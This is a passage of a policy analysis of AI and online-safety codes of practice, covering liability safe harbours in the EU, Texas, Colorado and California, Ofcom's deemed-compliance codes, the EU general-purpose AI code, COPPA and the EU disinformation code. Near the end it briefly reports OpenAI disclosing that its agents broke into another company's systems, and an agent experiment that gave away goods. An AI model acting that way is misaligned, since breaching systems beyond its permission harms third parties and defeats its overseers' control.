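A risk assessment that a developer wrote to satisfy the code could become the patient's best evidence against the company. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court also has to protect trade secrets.

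A developer of a simple chatbot could also argue that bad advice in a conversation is only information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. A claimant would answer that the software that produced the advice was defective. It is hard to predict which view the courts will take.

Companies cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, but an app maker and a model developer can agree which of them will bear the cost. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the code does not clarify liability further down the supply chain or offer model contract clauses. A small app maker therefore has to negotiate its own terms with a much larger supplier.

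### Defences in American state law

Several American states have tried a more direct approach, giving companies a legal defence if they follow a recognised framework. These states often refer to the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks.

A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Morgan Lewis's summary, *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025), lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a separate safe harbour. The statute itself, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, seems to offer less. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including testing, feedback from others and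 an internal review. The reference to NIST is part of the internal review provision, so a company relying on it has to follow the framework, or another recognised one, and also find the violation through its own review.

This defence is probably most useful to a large company that finds one of its teams has done something forbidden. It applies only to claims under this law, which only the Texas attorney general can bring. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for each violation that the company cannot cure. If a family sued under ordinary Texas negligence law, the company could not use the defence, but it could still offer its NIST programme as evidence of care.

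Colorado had a broader rule. Its 2024 AI law required companies using AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care, and they could show this by running a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed a bill to repeal and replace that law on 14 May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. The new law drops both the duty of care and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Losing the defences matters little to companies because the duty is gone too.

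Neither state protected companies from ordinary injury claims. California's SB 813 would have done so in its original form, which let private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. Lawmakers weakened the protection in stages:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
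| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified product took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | No protection, but missing one of the new voluntary standards does not in itself create liability |
| Law signed on 9 September 2026 | An audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The April 2025 presumption would have been weaker than it sounds, because a person suing for negligence already has to prove that the company did not take due care, and the amendments would have let contrary evidence overcome the presumption. It might mainly have helped developers get weak cases dismissed early.

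The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives courts much the same instructions as section 50 does in the UK. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors, and no company has to hire one. Auditors can charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The rule on evidence may have little effect at first, because it applies only to audits under a standard identified through the new scheme. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported the law, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade body, opposed it, saying a California-specific regime could further fragment regulation.

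A few US states protect companies from some private claims in a related field, data security. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence to certain negligence-type claims over data breaches if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

### Should the protection cover claims by injured people?

The case for wider protection is that it rewards investment in safety. A developer that pays for months of outside testing cannot know whether a jury will think it was enough, and after a serious accident almost any missing test can look like an obvious mistake. If following a code limited its liability, the developer would know what legal protection it was getting for its spending. It might also write franker risk assessments if it did not expect them to be quoted in court. Academics and civil society experts who supported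 the original SB 813 argued that the bill would give companies an incentive to meet state-of-the-art requirements, and that legal clarity would help people trust and adopt AI.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, gives an example of how injured people could lose the ability to sue. A company puts certified driving software into its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill's first version, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer, because neither had intended the death. The family would have borne the loss, although it had no say in the certification and no way to check it.

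Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, told the committee that courts can already take good standards into account. A company that followed a demanding standard has a persuasive defence without any special rule, and an injured person should not lose a claim because of a weak one. This seems right, though it does not help a careful company avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

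There is also a good reason to treat regulators and injured people differently. If Ofcom finds that a measure does not work, it can amend the code and demand more from companies in future, but this would not compensate someone who has already been injured.

The Judiciary Committee worried that private certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards, and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. A public regulator has no such commercial interest in approving a weak code. But if following the EU code were a full defence, a developer could escape liability for its own poor choice of tests and safeguards.

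In Connecticut, a company that followed a recognised cybersecurity framework does not have to pay punitive damages for a data breach, the extra sums meant to punish a defendant, unless it was grossly negligent or worse. Victims can still claim compensation for what they lost. A similar compromise for AI would give developers some reward for following a code without stopping injured people from recovering their losses.

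Lawmakers could go further if they also set up a compensation fund. The United States largely protects vaccine manufacturers from lawsuits and pays injured people from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines. A fund for AI would be harder to design because nobody has good figures on how often AI products injure people or how much the worst accidents might cost.

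## Do endorsed codes raise safety practice or hold it at a minimum?

An endorsed code can raise safety practice at companies that were doing less than it recommends, while removing some of the legal reason for other companies to keep doing more. The second effect should be stronger in the UK, where following a code gives firm protection and many measures are exact, than in the EU, where the code protects developers less and leaves more to their judgement. Nobody has measured either effect well for AI developers, so most of the evidence is about social media and older schemes.

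### How a code can raise practice

A company and a regulator will argue less about whether a file-sharing service uses hash-matching than about what counts as a "proportionate" measure, which they can dispute for years. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, made this point to MPs in October 2026, arguing that until a code exists, Ofcom has nothing to measure a company's response against and cannot proceed to enforcement (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

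A code can also spread the better companies' methods. Ofcom explained in 2024 that some of its measures record what certain providers already did, so that it can push other high-risk providers to do the same. Its first codes on illegal content contained more than 40 measures (Ofcom, *Time for tech firms to act*, 2024). Child protection charities, many of which want much tougher rules, wrote in a joint paper published by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026) that the first codes had "established a needed floor".

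### How the same code can hold practice down

Suppose a video service employs a team to find new ways people get self-harm videos past its filters, and the relevant code does not recommend such a team. If the service takes every measure the code does recommend, it can close the team and still count as complying with its safety duties. It might keep the team to please advertisers or avoid bad publicity, but the law probably does not require it to.

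Whether users gain or lose overall depends on which companies change their practice. Suppose eight small services have a million users each and deal with 50% of complaints within a day, while two large services have 20 million users each and deal with 95%. If a new code recommends 80% and every service moves to exactly that figure, the rate rises for 8 million users and falls for 40 million.

The average service improves from 59% to 80%. But most people use the two large services, so the average weighted by users falls from 87.5% to 80%. A regulator that counted compliant companies would report success even though most users would be worse off.

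Frontier AI resembles this example in that a few developers serve most users. If one or two of them cut their testing back to what a code requires, the loss could outweigh improvements at a dozen smaller companies.

### The dispute over Ofcom's codes

The Online Safety Act Network, which brings together campaign groups and academics, has made this criticism since Ofcom's first consultations. It objects that a service can find a serious risk in its own risk assessment, take all the recommended measures, and count as complying even if none of them deals with that risk.

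Ofcom's own register of risks covered livestreaming, posts that disappear after a short time, and recommendation systems that draw children towards harmful material. 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a briefing for MPs backed by the Network and ten other organisations, criticised the 40 measures in the draft children's code for not addressing all of these risks. It also warned that companies could "roll back" protections they had already designed for children of different ages, though it did not name a company that had done so.

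Other critics say the codes act as a ceiling on safety when they should be a floor. A peer made this criticism in a House of Lords debate in October 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Regret* (2025). The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, repeated it in *A roadmap for a better online future* (2026) and argued that deemed compliance discourages companies from inventing safer designs. A witness described the incentive as "not to do the best but to do exactly what you are told" in evidence published by the UK Parliament.

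Some companies that Ofcom regulates had a similar worry. Airbnb told Ofcom that if the codes were too prescriptive, a provider might adopt a recommended measure to be sure of complying instead of investing in something more effective. Booking.com, Meta and Reddit also feared unnecessary or counterproductive changes. Companies have an obvious interest in looser rules, but they and the campaigners expected much the same behaviour.

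The critics also object to how Ofcom chooses its measures. According to the 5Rights Foundation briefing, Ofcom read the Act as allowing only methods the industry had already tried, and left out even some already in use, such as proactive moderation. It also weighed companies' costs more carefully than the harm to victims, according to the briefing. A code written this way can bring weak companies up to existing practice but will seldom take the best companies beyond it.

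The OSA Network's *Statement on Ofcom's Illegal Harms Code of Practice* describes how Ofcom weakened one measure. The draft code recommended that services take down illegal content swiftly. After comments from a small number of companies, Ofcom limited this to cases where removal is "technically feasible", and victims' groups learned of the change when the final version came out.

### Ofcom's reply

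In December 2024, Ofcom answered the main criticism by pointing out that Parliament, not Ofcom, gave the codes their legal effect. The Act also requires measures to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what to do. The Network had proposed an extra measure requiring every provider to address all the risks in its own assessment. Ofcom rejected this because providers would not know how to qualify for the protection, and Ofcom could not judge whether the cost was proportionate without knowing what the measure involved.

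Ofcom made one change in response, which was to strengthen the final codes' measures on internal governance so that companies have formal arrangements for reporting and auditing risks that remain after they have followed the codes. It also noted that companies are free to do more than the codes recommend, but the critics were complaining that companies have too little reason to.

Ofcom has a good case on the Network's proposed measure, because a company can hardly earn firm legal protection by following an instruction as vague as "address all your risks". Smith adds that the Act must also be predictable for users, since a platform unsure what the law requires may delete lawful posts to be safe. A rule designed for the biggest social networks could also be very hard on small providers, such as a volunteer who runs a gardening forum. The government estimated that the Act would cover 25,000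 British providers, 80% of which had fewer than ten employees.

Still, Ofcom probably had more room than it used. Its codes already contain three kinds of measure:

| Kind of measure | Example from Ofcom | Likely effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Use hash-matching to find known child abuse images | Easy to check, but gives no legal reason to use a better tool as well |
| Outcome-based | Make illegal content disappear from search results or rank lower | Leaves room for better methods, but not for a better result than the code asks for |
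| General | Track new and increasing kinds of illegal harm | Can cover new dangers, but a company may do it badly and still claim to have done it |

*OSA Codes of Practice*, an analysis published by the Network, suggests making more use of measures that set an objective and a process. For example, Ofcom could recommend that a company whose service has a high risk from livestreaming choose a safeguard, set a target, check the results each quarter and change the safeguard if it misses the target. Ofcom could check whether the company had done this. The company would be protected even if its safeguard worked poorly, but it would at least have had to try one.

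The Molly Rose Foundation wants the government to remove both deemed compliance and the requirement for clear and detailed measures. Removing only the requirement would be worse for users than the present rule, because companies would get complete protection for following vague instructions. Removing deemed compliance would bring the UK closer to the EU, where a company can follow the code and still have to defend its choices.

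### What Ofcom has added since

Ofcom promised in 2024 to keep raising its expectations, and in June 2025 a government minister told the Lords that the codes were "the foundation, not the limit", according to Westminster Brief. The measures added in 2026 partly support these statements. Hash-matching for intimate images and detection of previously unknown child abuse images both go beyond the first codes, and the detection measure partly addresses the complaint about proactive moderation.

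The November package also deals with design. Murray lists a measure to remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. Under another, services that protect only some accounts from grooming by strangers should now use highly effective age checks to identify children's accounts. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) presents the package as strengthened rules that require more robust measures from sites and apps.

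These changes show that Ofcom can strengthen the code, but under section 49 a company still has no duty to go beyond the current version.

In October 2026, Ofcom reported that the new measures had not "significantly" changed how many children suffer harm from social media, according to *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026). In November, the chair of a House of Lords committee noted that this finding came nine months after the children's duties took effect.

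Jeremy Wright, the former minister whose department drew up the plans for the Act, told the same committee that the lack of change might mean the regulator was keeping pace with a growing number of harms. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the Act's approach, thought it was too early to judge because the codes arrived late and enforcement had only just begun (the transcript is uncorrected). Both explanations are plausible, but if the codes had forced large improvements at the services children use most, some sign should probably have appeared by then. The finding fits the view that the codes mostly confirmed what big platforms already did, though it cannot show that any platform reduced its safety measures because of them.

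### Why the EU code has no fixed ceiling

Developers would find it harder to treat the EU code as a checklist. Its signatories promise state-of-the-art evaluations, so when researchers find a much better test, signatories may have to adopt it, or something equally good, even if the code has not changed.

Letting developers set their own risk tiers also avoids capping safety practice at a fixed level, but it does not guarantee a high minimum standard, because a less cautious developer can choose lenient limits.

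This flexibility makes it harder for developers to know whether they have done enough. A provider in the UK can install hash-matching, keep the records and be fairly confident that it has complied on that point, whereas a signatory to the EU code can test a model for months and still not know whether officials will accept the tests. The EU could not easily fix this by giving signatories the UK's protection, because a developer that counted as complying by staying within limits it had chosen would be setting its own legal duty.

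Lawmakers face a choice between exact measures that give developers firm legal protection and open-ended measures that give them less. A code could combine the two, with exact rules for matters that change slowly, such as incident-reporting deadlines, and open-ended rules for matters that change quickly, such as testing for dangerous abilities. The EU code already does this to some extent.

Open-ended measures can also create bad incentives. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, written while the code was in draft, warned that companies lose their incentive to exceed the minimum if regulators enforce voluntary extras as strictly as legal duties. If a developer writes an unusually strict limit into its safety framework, the AI Office could later use that limit against it, so the developer's lawyers may advise a looser one. The article suggested separating core requirements from aspirational best practices.

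A developer that invents a better test may also raise the standard it has to meet. It might therefore keep the test secret, or publish it so that competitors have to pay for the same work. If all the leading developers cut their testing budgets together, the state of the art might stop advancing. The code works best at raising safety practice while at least one developer, university or government institute keeps producing better methods and publishing them.

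### How the EU code compares with what developers already did

Stelling and colleagues' 2025 study gives the best picture of how demanding the code was for leading developers. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched each safety and security measure in the code's third draft, which grouped the measures under 16 commitments. The documents included safety frameworks and the model cards that companies publish with new models. For most of the measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies.

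This suggests that the drafters mostly collected existing promises and asked every signatory to make them. On paper, the code was therefore a fairly small step for the leading developers, while companies without a safety framework had much more to do. The study compared documents and did not check what companies did. It also used the third draft of the code, which differs in places from the final text.

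Even a code that only repeats existing promises can be useful. A company can quietly drop a voluntary policy when a competitor gets ahead, but a signatory that does so has to explain itself to the AI Office. The code may therefore do more to keep the best developers from weakening their safety practices than to improve those practices. That could matter a lot, because developers release new models under heavy commercial pressure.

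AI agents are a harder test, because there was much less existing practice to copy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, examines how the AI Act and the code deal with systems that pursue goals over time with little human oversight. It finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to the deliberate misuse of agents, whereas the code requires extensive prevention and cybersecurity measures. On misuse, at least, the code goes well beyond restating the law.

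The article is more critical of the approach as a whole. It argues that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that the wide discretion left to companies could weaken the limits on agents. Its example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it at its own headquarters.

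The losses were trivial, but they show how a good result in one setting can mislead a developer about another. A signatory might follow the code and test an agent thoroughly in its own laboratory, but customers might then connect the agent to tools and people that the testers never considered. The code's open wording lets officials ask about this, but no checklist specifies how many settings are enough to test.

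### What happened under the US children's privacy scheme

The American children's privacy law, COPPA, also has a deemed-compliance provision, which has the longest record of the schemes that resemble Ofcom's codes. Private organisations write guidelines that must protect children at least as well as the official rule, and submit them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for approval. Each programme's operator must check its members every year and discipline those that fall short.

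Reyes and colleagues tested the results in a 2018 study, *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*. They ran 5,855 free Android apps for children on modified phones, used software to tap the screens at random, and recorded what data each app sent out. Random tapping cannot give a parent's consent, so an app that sent personal data during the test had probably done so without that consent.

About 57% of the apps in the sample may have broken the law. Potential violations were also common among the 237 apps certified under approved programmes, and the researchers found no clear sign that certification had raised privacy standards.

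Weak checking seems to have been a large part of the problem. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes, had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised across its privacy seals, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. In 2021 another operator, Aristotle, left the scheme after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Its programme was the first to lose its place on the approved list, some 20 years after the scheme began. The FTC has since required programmes to publish their membership lists and report more about how they work.

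This is better evidence about false claims of compliance than about whether codes hold practice at a minimum. Apps that broke the rules were below the minimum, and deemed compliance should not have protected them. The programmes also earned fees from the companies they checked, whereas neither Ofcom nor the AI Office sells certificates. But both depend heavily on what companies tell them. Outsiders could download a children's app and check what data it sent, but they usually cannot test how well a frontier developer protects its model weights. A false claim about that protection could therefore go undetected for much longer.

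### What happened to the EU disinformation code

The EU's disinformation code is a closer match in some ways. It began in 2018 as voluntary promises by large technology companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter. Critics found it too weak, and a stronger version followed in 2022 with 44 commitments and 128 measures. Thirty-four organisations initially signed the 2022 version, and each could choose which commitments to accept.

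Twitter withdrew from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. It still had to follow the Digital Services Act but no longer had to report on its commitments under the code. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code under that Act, with effect from July. From then on, the largest platforms' yearly independent audits would also cover their commitments under the code.

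Several companies cut their commitments shortly before the code gained legal weight. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not take up the fact-checking commitments, which it did not consider appropriate or effective for its services. Democracy Reporting International, a research and campaign group, calculated that large platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures they had signed up to in 2022.

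The timing suggests, but does not prove, that companies promise more when breaking a promise has few consequences for them. American politics had also turned sharply against fact-checking that winter, and some of the companies might have dropped those commitments anyway. Disinformation is also a more divisive subject than the theft of model weights, and few companies would want to argue in public for weaker security.

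The general-purpose AI code had a legal role from the beginning, so its signatories knew roughly what they were accepting. They can reject a whole chapter but not individual measures, which makes it harder to drop an unpopular one quietly. But they can leave at any time or decline to sign an updated version. If the AI Office makes the next version much stricter, it may end up holding fewer companies to higher standards.

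### Can a code keep up with AI?

Codes do change faster than statutes. The British government published its plans for the Online Safety Act in 2019, and Parliament passed it in 2023. Ofcom and the EU drafters needed between eight and 20 months for each of these steps:

| Code or change | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's first illegal content codes | Consultation, November 2023 | In force, March 2025 | 16 months |
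| Ofcom's fast-tracked measure on intimate images | Consultation, June 2025 | Probably in force, autumn 2026 | About 16 months |
| The rest of Ofcom's 2025 package | Consultation, June 2025 | Expected in force, early 2027 | About 20 months |
| EU general-purpose AI code | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | 8 months |

Even these times look long compared with the pace of AI development. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release five during a 20-month update. The EU could probably write a new version faster than Ofcom, because the EU code does not need parliamentary scrutiny, but the EU has promised a review only every two years.

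How quickly a code goes out of date depends largely on its wording. The EU code was a year old when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. The code already listed loss of control as a risk that signatories must assess, so it needed no amendment before anyone could ask whether OpenAI had assessed that risk properly. Ofcom's codes were less suited to Grok, because they recommend hash-matching, which finds known images, and a chatbot can make new ones. Ofcom recognises this difficulty and is less likely to recommend a specific tool when the technology is changing quickly.

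Regulators could also update codes faster by consulting less, but the Network objected to the "technically feasible" change partly because Ofcom had not consulted victims' groups about it. A rushed measure could also harm users' privacy or lock companies into a poor tool. The intimate images measure is a more promising model, because Ofcom had consulted on it before deciding to fast-track it. The AI Office could do something similar by revising one part of the Safety and Security chapter when a new danger appears and leaving the rest for the two-year review.
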